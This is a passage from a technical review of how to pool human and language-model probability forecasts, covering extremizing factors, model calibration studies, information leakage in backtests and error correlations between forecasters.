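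SAGE kept the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on a question and gave more weight to the newest of these and to people who had good records, updated often in small steps or wrote detailed reasons. It moved individual forecasts toward the middle to correct for overconfidence, averaged them, adjusted the average for extremeness, and then added the machine forecast. In the best version, a machine forecast counted as much as eight average people on questions with a time series and as much as four on other questions. The machine's share of the weight on a time-series question was therefore 29% with twenty average people active and 80% with two.

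The best official version scored 0.3065 on a Brier scale from 0 to 2, while the control group's best pool scored 0.3398. Benjamin and colleagues then worked out where the advantage came from by adding SAGE's components one at a time.

| Forecasts and method | Advantage over best control pool | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, SAGE's human pooling method | 0.010 | 31% |
| Both groups' forecasts, SAGE's human pooling method | 0.032 | 97% |
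| Both groups' forecasts plus machine forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

The middle row shows why the main result is weaker evidence for hybrids than it seems. SAGE's best version used the control group's forecasts as well as its own participants', so it pooled forecasts from about twice as many people as its rival. Some of the gain may come from the extra people rather than the models. In a separate comparison, pools of people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than pools of people who hadn't. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, adding it to the pool improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these separate effects was statistically significant.

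Machine forecasts were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues removed random participants from the data, the human pool became less accurate, but including the machine forecasts reduced the loss of accuracy. The models and the people also did well on different questions. Across 153 questions, the scores of the best model and the best human pool had a correlation of only 0.3. Because this correlation is between scores rather than forecasts, it can't be used directly in the formula for the linear factor, but it is consistent with people and models using different information.

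The best version of SAGE extremized less than its rivals, which Benjamin and colleagues name as the main difference in how it pooled human forecasts. It anti-extremized the human average at the start of the season, then gradually raised the factor until it was extremizing lightly by the end. SAGE made this adjustment before adding the machine forecasts, so its success doesn't show what factor the combined pool needed.

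In the earlier IARPA tournament, the more skilled crowds needed smaller factors, whereas SAGE's factor rose as its weights shifted toward people with good records. The likely reason is that many of SAGE's paid recruits were overconfident. At the start of the season, SAGE had little data on them and had to weight them more equally, so their average could have been too extreme already. Once the better forecasters dominated the pool, the larger problem would have been that averages are usually too moderate.

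## Experiments on extremizing language-model forecasts

SAGE adjusted its human average before adding the machine forecasts. When a crowd includes language models, their forecasts may need adjusting too, to be more extreme if the models are too cautious and less extreme if they are overconfident. Published tests have found both problems, sometimes in fairly similar models.

### Do language models hedge?

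The argument that language models forecast too cautiously comes mainly from the AIA Forecaster report of November 2025, in which Alur and colleagues write that the models hedge toward 50%. A model may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%, and it may give 95% to one that is practically certain in case something unexpected happens. Alur and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, but they didn't test this.

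The paper gives two examples, both from OpenAI's o3 model. One question asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, o3 estimated a 0.13% chance that he would lose it in any given week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. It then forecast a 97% chance that he would keep it, citing a possible time trial in Paris and the risk of a Wikipedia error. That does look like hedging. Extremizing by 1.73 would raise the forecast to 99.8%, close to the 99.4% estimate based on the record's age.

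The other question was whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over the next month. The model found that it had risen in about 61% of past months, and forecast 60%. The index rose, but that doesn't show that 60% was too cautious. Extremizing away from 50% would have raised the forecast to 67% without any new evidence, while extremizing away from a baseline of 61% would have lowered it to about 59%.

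### The correction test

Corrections are better tested on many questions. Alur and colleagues applied several corrections to forecasts on the 498 ForecastBench questions and compared the Brier scores. The uncorrected forecasts had a score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Factor set at 1.73 | Fitted to the other questions in the set | Fitted to a different data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
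| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression (any rising curve) | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line in probability | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The rows may not all start from the same forecasts. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 is for the plain mean of the ten runs, without the supervisor. With the supervisor but no correction, the score was 0.1125. The Platt scaling score of 0.1076 equals the published score of the full system, which includes the supervisor, although one sentence in the report describes it as Platt scaling of the plain mean. If the 0.1076 does include the supervisor, the correction improved the score by 0.0049 instead of 0.0064.

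The log-odds row can't include the supervisor, because the formula needs the ten separate forecasts. Its improvement of 0.0055 combines the effects of extremizing and of switching from an arithmetic to a log-odds mean, and there is no score for the log-odds mean alone. Either way, extremizing seems to have improved the score by 4% or 5%.

Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. The rough method used for the Metaculus test gives a standard error of about 0.003 for an improvement measured on 498 questions, so a gain of 0.005 is less than two standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the questions concern share prices over the same few weeks, and share prices tend to rise and fall together.

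The last column of the table is the most useful for anyone who must set a factor in advance. Platt scaling fitted to an earlier forecasting data set improved the score by 0.0036, a little over half the improvement from the fixed factor. If that row includes the supervisor, the correction accounted for only 0.0021 of the improvement. Isotonic regression, which can more easily fit chance patterns in a data set, lost nearly all of its benefit on new questions.

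Alur and colleagues took the factor of 1.73 from the theorem on robust aggregation, which doesn't cover log odds, rather than tuning it to the benchmark. In hindsight, the best factor for their system was 2.27. For the superforecasters' median on the same questions it was 1.72, well above the 1.32 that the Good Judgment Project had used for its superforecaster teams. Because the questions were the same, a series of unsurprising outcomes would have raised both 2.27 and 1.72.

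It is also unclear how much the supervisor adds. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read the ten forecasts and write its own without further searches, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. They found that the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The searching supervisor did better on ForecastBench, but not on their second benchmark of 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. On that benchmark, the full system scored 0.1258 and a version without the supervisor scored 0.1242. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a similar supervisor on a newer system and found it worse than a plain mean.

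### Hedging is not private information

The best extremizing factor for a pool can be above 1 because each run's forecasts are underconfident, or because calibrated runs draw on different evidence. Only the second explanation would mean that agreement among the runs justifies extra confidence. The published scores make it possible to roughly distinguish the two.

The Brier score of the mean forecast is lower than the average score of the ten runs by exactly D, the measure of disagreement in the variance proof. A single run scored 0.1182 and the mean scored 0.1140, so D is about 0.004, and a typical run was six or seven percentage points from the mean.

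For calibrated runs, the linear factor would be V/(V − D). If a typical run was 20 percentage points from the baseline, the variance V is 0.04 and the factor is about 1.1. If it was 30 points away, the factor is about 1.05. Both are far below 2.27, even allowing for the change from probability to log odds.

Random error near the ends of the scale doesn't explain the difference either. Such error hardly affects the median of the ten runs, yet the median scored 0.1138, almost the same as the mean. Most of the extremizing that gave the best score must therefore reflect individual runs' forecasts being too close to 50%, or chance in which questions were included.

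A single forecaster who says 70% for events that happen 81% of the time needs an extremizing factor of 1.73, even without being pooled with anyone else. Correcting that forecaster is worthwhile, but the improvement isn't evidence about what other forecasters know. This is another reason, in a crowd of people and language models, to recalibrate the models' forecasts before combining them with people's, instead of extremizing the combined forecast more strongly.

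### Fifteen models without search

Extremizing would have been a mistake for the crowd of fifteen language models in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.6. Douven prompted them to rely on their training, not to search, and to think briefly. The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The most reliable results are for 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, 44 of which resolved yes.

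| Pool | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Log-odds mean, ten commercial models | 0.360 |
| Log-odds mean, five small models | 0.378 |
| Weights learned by a neural network | 0.264 |
| Weights learned by logistic regression | 0.241 |

A score above 0.25 proves that the pool was too extreme on these questions. Let x be a forecast's distance from 50%. Its Brier score is 0.25 + x² − x if the event falls on the side it favors, and 0.25 + x² + x otherwise. Write S for the average of x over all the questions, counting it as negative wherever the forecast was on the wrong side. The pool's score is then

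Brier score = 0.25 + average of x² − S

A score above 0.25 means that S is smaller than the average of x². The linear factor that would have given the best score is S divided by twice the average of x², so it must be below one half. Any pool that does worse than a constant forecast of 50% would therefore have scored best with its distance from 50% cut by more than half.

The arithmetic mean was on the right side of 50% for 48 of the 94 questions, and it gave true statements no higher probabilities than false ones. If its forecasts contained no information, its score of 0.313 implies that they were typically 25 percentage points from 50%. Extremizing them by 1.73 would then have worsened the score to about 0.39.

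The log-odds mean did even worse because it gives extra influence to whichever model is nearly certain, and these models were nearly certain without good reason.

Logistic regression with learned weights lowered the score from 0.313 to 0.241, but forecasting 50% on every question would have achieved 0.063 of that 0.072 improvement. The regression beat the arithmetic mean on 46 questions, and the number of questions on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50% was also 46. This would be expected if the regression mostly pulled forecasts toward 50%, doing slightly worse than the mean where the mean was on the right side and much better where it was on the wrong side.

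Douven's more optimistic explanation is that the models make different errors and the regression learned to use one model's errors to offset another's. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowers the pooled forecast. Some evidence for this explanation is that the regression ranked true statements above false ones 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the arithmetic mean.

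A search for simple formulas that imitate the neural network produced one that uses only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. It subtracts Haiku's probability from Gemini's and treats the difference as log odds. This formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, nearly as good as the regression. Because a difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, the formula's forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, and this narrow range may explain much of its success.

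### When the model already knows the answer

Researchers usually test forecasting systems on past questions, so a system may have access to information about the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage of this information through the training data, which may include reports of what happened, from leakage through the inputs, such as a search result published after the forecast date.

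Douven measured the effect of training data by comparing questions that resolved before and after each model's training cutoff. Every model with enough earlier questions did better on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the earlier questions and 44% of the later ones. On the original set of 208 questions, which includes many earlier ones, the small models' mean forecast had a Brier score 36% worse than the commercial models' mean forecast. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth in the ranking of models.

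Leakage can also make a model look too cautious, because the model may be right more often without becoming more confident. Douven found this pattern in Anthropic's models on questions they might have seen answered, whereas the two larger Gemini models gave more extreme forecasts on such questions.

Suppose a model always says 70%, and the events it favors happen 70% of the time on new questions but 90% of the time on questions from before its training cutoff. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the events would happen 80% of the time, and the best extremizing factor would be 1.64. The right factor for new questions is 1, because the model is already calibrated on them. Fitting the factor to old questions and then using it on new ones would make the model overconfident.

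This probably isn't the main explanation for the AIA Forecaster's factor, since Alur and colleagues chose o3 partly because its training data ended before the events in their benchmarks. They were more concerned about search. When they asked for information about the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024, the search service returned a share price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an older page.

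They estimate that about 1.65% of search responses revealed later information. Removing every response that their detector flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Leakage was much worse with an open-weight OpenAI model. It got the best score of any model on their prediction-market benchmark, but they then found that 17% of its news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

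### Calibration of newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The benchmark, KalshiBench, gives models only the text of the question. All the questions resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. Nel concluded that every model was overconfident. Nel also concluded that extended reasoning made calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which reasoned at the greatest length, had the largest calibration error.

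The second conclusion probably rests on misinterpreted confidence numbers. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%, so it was evidently reporting confidence in its own answer. Nel's scoring therefore treats a confident "no" from GPT-5.2 as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Kimi seem to have sometimes reported confidence in "yes" and sometimes confidence in their own answer.

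Nel's figures for average confidence avoid the problem, because they measure how far a number is from 50% in either direction.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stood out, and little evidence remained that longer reasoning was the cause.

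Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instructions, so its individual forecasts are usable. Events it gave more than 90% happened 14 times out of 20, and events it gave less than 10% happened 7 times out of 36. Fitting a calibration slope to Nel's published counts gives about 0.5, which would turn a forecast of 70% into 60%. The AIA Forecaster's 2.27 would instead move forecasts away from 50%.

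*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results on Prophet Arena, a benchmark of 1,367 events from prediction markets. Every model gets the same news summaries and current market prices. Many models had small calibration errors, and the models that Yang and colleagues selected for comparison had smaller errors than the market.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. A model that is given the market price can match the market's calibration by copying the price. The 1,367 events also contain 72,136 yes-or-no questions, an average of 53 per event. An event such as the basketball championship produces one question per team, and all but one resolve as no. A model can look well calibrated across such a set by giving most of the options a very low probability, even if its forecasts on close questions are poorly calibrated.

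Murphy's system searches the web and answers ForecastBench questions, as the AIA Forecaster does, so its results are the most relevant recent measurement for extremizing. Murphy ran it on 400 questions from autumn 2025. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, Platt scaling gave no clear improvement overall. Murphy also tried pulling the average of several runs toward 50%, using cross-validation to set the amount, and the best amount was zero. So there was no general need to move the pooled forecasts toward or away from 50%.

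In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling did help. Murphy measures the gain on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better. The index rose by 1.48 points when the model did not see market prices and by only 0.72 when it did, because the prices had already corrected part of the same error. For a system with an index of about 70, those gains correspond to reductions in the Brier score of roughly 0.009 and 0.004.

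An overall factor near 1 can also result from errors that cancel out. Murphy found overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, a public statistics database. The system answers DBnomics questions with a simple statistical model, not the language model, so the underconfidence there isn't evidence that Gemini's forecasts are underconfident. A single factor for the whole benchmark would have combined forecasts from both models.

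### Search, prompts and training

These studies differ in their models, questions and methods, so comparing them can't show what makes a model's forecasts underconfident or overconfident. A few experiments changed one thing at a time.

Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster with and without search on live prediction markets in August 2025, when nobody could know the outcomes. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. By the same argument as for Douven's models, a score above 0.25 means that the forecasts without search were more than twice as far from 50% as they should have been. Alur and colleagues don't mention turning off the system's usual extremizing, which may have made this worse.

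The 64 markets may exaggerate the difference search makes, because a market often closes early when something surprising happens, and only a system that reads the news would know about it. On 1,750 markets that stayed open, the forecasts were typically 23 points from the market price with search and 30 points without. On ForecastBench, removing search raised the Brier score only from 0.1140 to 0.1230. So a model without news is not always overconfident, but it forecasts badly when the world has changed since its training and it doesn't allow for that.

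A model that searches for news can become overconfident by counting the same news twice. Murphy tested this by having a model rate the strength of the evidence from each search, adding up the ratings in log odds, and multiplying the sum by a number chosen to give the best score. For the best version, that number was 0.35, so the evidence had only about a third of its apparent strength, either because the articles overlapped or because the ratings were too high. Murphy chose the number on the same 80 questions used for scoring, so it is only a rough guide.

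Asking a model to be calibrated has done little to improve its calibration. Nel told the models in the prompt that events they gave a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, but the models were still overconfident. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt was largely ineffective at reducing hedging.

Other changes to the instructions can affect how much runs disagree. When Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro keep a running summary of the evidence and its current probability, the typical spread between its runs on market questions fell from 9.4 points to 3.0, and the pooled forecast became more accurate. If the runs had disagreed because they had different useful evidence, reducing the disagreement should have made the pooled forecast less accurate. Most of the disagreement was therefore probably noise, which does not justify extremizing.

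The effect of training on confidence is the least settled question. Alur and colleagues attribute hedging to RLHF, while Nel suggests that RLHF causes overconfidence because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Neither compared the same model before and after RLHF.

Training a model to give good probabilities seems to reduce the need for correction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 for four models without such training, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for three trained models, which had less error to remove. It hardly changed how well any model ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones. The task concerned scientific evidence rather than world events, but calibration training could easily have the same effect on a forecasting system. If its builders then kept the old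 extremizing factor, they would be correcting an error that was mostly gone.

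## Measurements of how much people and language models share

The right extremizing factor depends on the forecasters' calibration and on how much their information overlaps. Researchers have measured overlap among language models more often than overlap between models and people. They use two kinds of correlation, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Overlap between models

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked which models a system should consult if it can use only five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament, such as whether Discord would announce plans to go public before July. The candidates were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting. The researchers scored all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts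 with at most three from any one model.

The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right outcome earns 100. The best team without the fine-tuned model scored 0.6 points lower, and the best teams without GPT-5 or without Gemini each scored less than 0.1 points lower.

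Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini were close substitutes, and mixing them gained at most 0.6 points over the better one alone.

These effects are small, since a loss of 1.7 points means giving the actual outcomes about 1.2% less probability, as a geometric average. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best teams and to score them, and they gave no confidence intervals. They trust the ranking of the models more than the sizes of the gaps between them.

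Any disagreement helps an average, but it justifies extremizing only if it reflects different information. The researchers collected the evidence for each question in advance and put it in a fixed prompt, so the models seem to have read the same material. If so, Grok's forecasts differed because of its training, the way it weighed the evidence, or chance, and not because it found different news. The study's measure of disagreement compares forecasts with each other and ignores outcomes, so it can't show whether Grok's disagreement reflected different information. Douven defines diversity more strictly, as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the forecasts.

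Experiments that control the evidence address the question more directly. Xu and colleagues describe one in which giving each agent its own part of the evidence prevented herding, and the agents made more substantive revisions than when they all had the same evidence. In another, discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

### Why the gains stop at about three models

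Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, examined 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench. They formed 16 groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they set aside the most accurate model and tested whether pairs of weaker models could match it, for a total of 1,121 pairs. For some combination rules, they learned a weight for each model on half of the questions and tested the result on the other half.

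| Rule for combining two weaker models | Pairs at least as good as the group's best model | Pairs at least as good as both their members |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 95.7% |

With learned weights on probabilities, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. This makes pairs look better than they are, because each group had about 70 pairs on average and the comparison uses whichever pair did best on the test questions. The 28.1% figure is a fairer measure, but even it may be slightly too high, since some ForecastBench questions combine several events and related parts of one question could end up in both halves of the data.

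The weights don't have to add up to 1, so these rules can also extremize or anti-extremize. Weights on log odds move a forecast toward or away from 50%, while weights on probabilities can pull every forecast toward 0%. Only weights on probabilities can correct models that generally give "yes" too much probability, which may explain part of the gap between 7.5% and 28.1%. Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating the models individually could not generally account for the gains, so combining them also helped.

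Pools larger than pairs added little. With learned weights on probabilities, the number of groups in which some pool matched the best model rose from 11 for pairs to 12 for pools of three, then returned to 11 for pools of four and five. With learned weights on log odds, the number rose from 8 to 11 and stayed there.

This kind of plateau follows from simple arithmetic. If all models are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated, averaging n of them achieves 1 − 1/n of the improvement from averaging an unlimited number. Two models give half of that maximum improvement, three give two thirds and five give 80%, whatever the correlation is. The correlation determines the size of the maximum improvement.

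Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate that limit for yes-or-no answers. In their model, a hidden difficulty affects all the language models. If each is right 80% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.5, even the best possible rule for combining infinitely many models' answers is wrong about 12% of the time, rising to 17% if the correlation is 0.8. Their experiments used exam questions and film reviews, so they don't show how high the limit is for forecasts of world events.

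### Counting effective forecasters

The most direct measurement of shared errors is in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability, without any reasoning, on each of 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models saw each question's title and background but didn't search for news. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of +0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does.

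The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three are "a single oracle with noise" and that consulting all of them is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent models. The usual formula for the effective number of forecasters gives a lower figure:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × error correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

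The figure of 1.3 is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of models with this correlation, since 1/0.77 is 1.30.

An effective number of 1.18 corresponds to a 15% cut in squared error, so the second and third models help more than such a low number suggests. The published scores confirm this. The three models had Brier scores of 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. These scores, the models' error correlations and their average biases imply that any two of the models typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points on a question. The plain average of the three would have scored about 0.150, better than the best model alone. By comparison, averaging ten runs of the AIA Forecaster improved its score by only 4%.

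Some of these questions resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have known the answers. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right, and found a mean error correlation of 0.78. This check is weaker than it seems because it removes shared successes but keeps every shared failure.

All three models also gave "yes" too much probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Extremizing away from 50% can't fix this bias, and it worsens forecasts that are wrongly above 50%. Correcting the bias requires an intercept, as in Platt scaling.

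### Two correlations that measure different things

Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, which comes from a 2014 paper and was not measured on the 568 questions. An error correlation of 0.77 is unremarkable for yes-or-no questions, even between forecasters who share nothing, though the comparison makes language models seem exceptionally alike.

This is because both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, everyone who gave it a high probability has a large positive error, however they arrived at their forecast. In the earlier example of two calibrated forecasters who say 70% or 30%, the forecasts had zero correlation and the right linear factor was 2, but the errors have a correlation of 0.81.

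For two calibrated forecasters with equal variance V and the same Brier score B, on questions with a common baseline, the two measures are related by

error correlation = 1 − (1 − forecast correlation) × V / B

The forecasts of two skilled forecasters tend to correlate even when they have no sources in common, just as two accurate tests for the same disease tend to agree. The table shows how strong this correlation is for pairs of calibrated forecasters whose evidence is independent given the outcome, when the baseline probability is 50%.

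| Each forecaster says | Brier score of each | Forecast correlation | Error correlation | Right pool if both favor yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 69% |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 84% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 94% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 99% |

As the forecasters become more skilled, their forecast correlation rises and their error correlation falls, although they share no evidence in any row. The right extremizing factor d is 2 in every row. The linear factor falls from 1.92 to 1.22 only because skilled forecasts are already closer to 100%, so they have less room to rise.

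If the forecasters are calibrated, the correlation between their forecasts can therefore go straight into the linear formula. But that correlation reflects skill as well as shared sources, so the measure of shared sources is how far it exceeds the correlation that skill alone would produce. In the last row, a correlation of 0.64 means no overlap, but for forecasters who say 70% or 30%, it would mean substantial overlap.

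An error correlation alone gives almost no information about d. An error correlation of 0.81 implies a linear factor of 2 if the forecasts are 70% or 30%. If they are 90% or 10%, it implies a forecast correlation of 0.89 and a factor of 1.06. Spiro doesn't report how much each model's forecasts vary, so the 0.77 can't be converted into an extremizing factor.

Correlated errors can even be useful to someone who knows their structure. Turkmen and colleagues show that, if errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct, the information a new model adds equals the information its answers alone give about the correct answer, minus the information they share with the other models' answers, plus the information its errors share with the other models' errors. Shared errors add information because one model's answer can help reveal when another is wrong. Similarly, subtracting one forecast in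 the simulation removed extra copies of shared information.

### Overlap between people and models

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) measured error correlations between people and models on two datasets. They compared GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 forecasts by expert forecasters on 181 ForecastBench questions. They also compared GPT-5-mini's predictions with those of human forecasters for 43 social-science survey experiments from a program called TESS, where the forecasters predicted effect sizes instead of probabilities.

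They also tried several prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's. The table shows the ones they report in most detail.

| Prompt | Error correlation, ForecastBench | GPT-5's Brier score | Error correlation, TESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.216 |
| Guess the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.175 |
| Be contrarian | 0.498 | 0.216 | −0.338 |
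| Use reasoning unlike its own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.213 |
| Use reasoning unlike a person's | 0.985 | 0.453 | – |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | 0.439 | – |

Only the contrarian prompt reduced the correlation much. Across 12 pairings of prompts and data sets, the only negative correlation came from that prompt on TESS. Combining the model's predictions under that prompt with the human predictions cut the squared error on TESS from 0.00524 to 0.00490, while the ordinary prompt cut it to 0.00510. On ForecastBench, the best combination of human and model forecasts scored 0.153, against 0.154 for the recalibrated human forecasts alone.

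The ForecastBench error correlation of 0.963 isn't a reliable estimate of how much people and GPT-5 share, because both had oddly high Brier scores. The human forecasts scored 0.514 before recalibration, about twice the score from always saying 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 0.081 for superforecasters on the same benchmark. GPT-5 scored 0.451, and the contrarian prompt, which told it to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, more than halved that score. One possible explanation is that many outcomes were coded the wrong way round, which would give good forecasters high Brier scores and push their error correlation toward 1. The TESS correlation of 0.216 doesn't have this problem, but it concerns a different task and a smaller model.

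Byun and Wilder's theory is more useful. They consider someone who knows how good the human forecasts are and how they vary with the model's, but not how closely the model tracks the truth. This person adds a small multiple of the model's signal to the human forecast. Doing so is certain to reduce the squared error only if

largest plausible shared noise < smallest plausible link to the truth × noise share of the human forecasts

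The shared noise is the covariance between the human and model forecasts when the truth is fixed. The link is the covariance between the model's signal and the truth. The noise share is the fraction of the variance in the human forecasts that remains when the truth is fixed.

Suppose the truth and the model's signal both have a variance of 1, and the link between them is at least 0.5. If the human forecasts explain 60% of the variation in the truth, their noise share is 0.4, and adding the model is certain to help only if the shared noise is below 0.2. If they explain 90%, the shared noise has to be below 0.05, so more accurate human forecasts leave less room for overlap. In the 60% case, the model is guaranteed to reduce the squared error from 0.40 to 0.36 if there is no shared noise, but only to 0.39 if the shared noise is 0.1. When the shared noise is zero or negative, any model with a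 dependable positive link to the truth is certain to help.

For yes-or-no questions, the positive correlations don't support Byun and Wilder's conclusion that people and current models are in the difficult case, because the paper's measurements seem to use the plain error, forecast minus outcome. The forecasters in the table of independent evidence share no noise, yet their error correlations range from 0.36 to 0.96. A better test would take questions with similar baselines and correlate the human and model forecasts separately for events that happened and those that didn't. A correlation of about zero in both groups would support adding the human and model evidence together.

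The overlap may also vary by subject. Byun and Wilder fitted a line predicting human forecasts from the model's and compared its slope across topics. On ForecastBench, the slope for questions about closing prices differed by 0.95 from the slope for the remaining questions, while the slope for questions about data series differed by only 0.02. A single correlation or extremizing factor for a whole benchmark would hide such differences.

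According to Peng and colleagues, *Crowdsourced versus large language models forecasting* (Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) found that more accurate language model forecasts tend to correlate more strongly with the pooled forecasts of human crowds. Jeddi and colleagues call this the accuracy–correlation effect.

Better models may agree more with people because they have absorbed more of what people know, but greater skill alone would produce the same pattern. If a calibrated human crowd forecasts either 90% or 10%, and a calibrated model with entirely independent evidence forecasts either 70% or 30%, the correlation between their forecasts is 0.32. If the model improves until it also forecasts 90% or 10%, the correlation doubles to 0.64 without any common source. Rising agreement between people and models is therefore weak evidence that a mixed crowd has less to gain from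 extremizing in log odds.

### Models that copy people

Copying creates overlap unrelated to skill. The clearest case is GPT-4.5, whose forecasts on ForecastBench nearly repeated the market prices, with a correlation of 0.994. For two calibrated forecasters with that correlation, the linear extremizing factor would be only 1.003.

Partial copying is harder to spot than full copying. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 could revise their forecasts after seeing the median forecast of a human crowd, and their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. However, a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the revised forecasts.

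An invented example shows how such revisions affect a pool. Suppose a crowd and a model are both calibrated, with equal variance, a forecast correlation of 0.5 and a baseline of 50%. The crowd forecasts 60% and the model 80%. Their average is 70%, and the correct linear factor of 1.33 raises it to 77%. Suppose instead that the model is given the crowd's forecast first and moves halfway toward it, to 70%. Averaging this with the crowd's 60% gives 65%, because the crowd's forecast now counts three times as much as the model's original forecast. The correlation between the two forecasts has also risen to 0.87, so someone who applied the formula would use a factor of 1.07 and arrive at 66% instead of 77%, even though the two forecasts still contain all the original information.

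### People who consult models

People copying language models could affect far more forecasters than the reverse. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) raises the concern that an assistant might anchor many people on the same number, which would make the pooled forecast less accurate even if the assistant improved each person's forecast.

A calculation confirms that both can happen at once. Suppose a very large crowd of calibrated people each have a Brier score of 0.21, with a baseline of 50% and a correlation of 0.4 between any two forecasts. A model is as well informed as one more member of the crowd, and everyone then moves 30% of the way toward the model's forecast.

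| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people's forecasts | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Brier score of one person | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| Brier score of the average | 0.186 | 0.188 |
| Best linear factor | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Brier score after extremizing by that factor | 0.150 | 0.162 |

Every person becomes more accurate, but the plain average hardly changes. The combined forecast gets worse mainly after extremizing, because the model's errors no longer cancel out and extremizing magnifies them. The example shows only that improving each person's forecast doesn't guarantee a better combined forecast, since a much better-informed model could still improve the pool.

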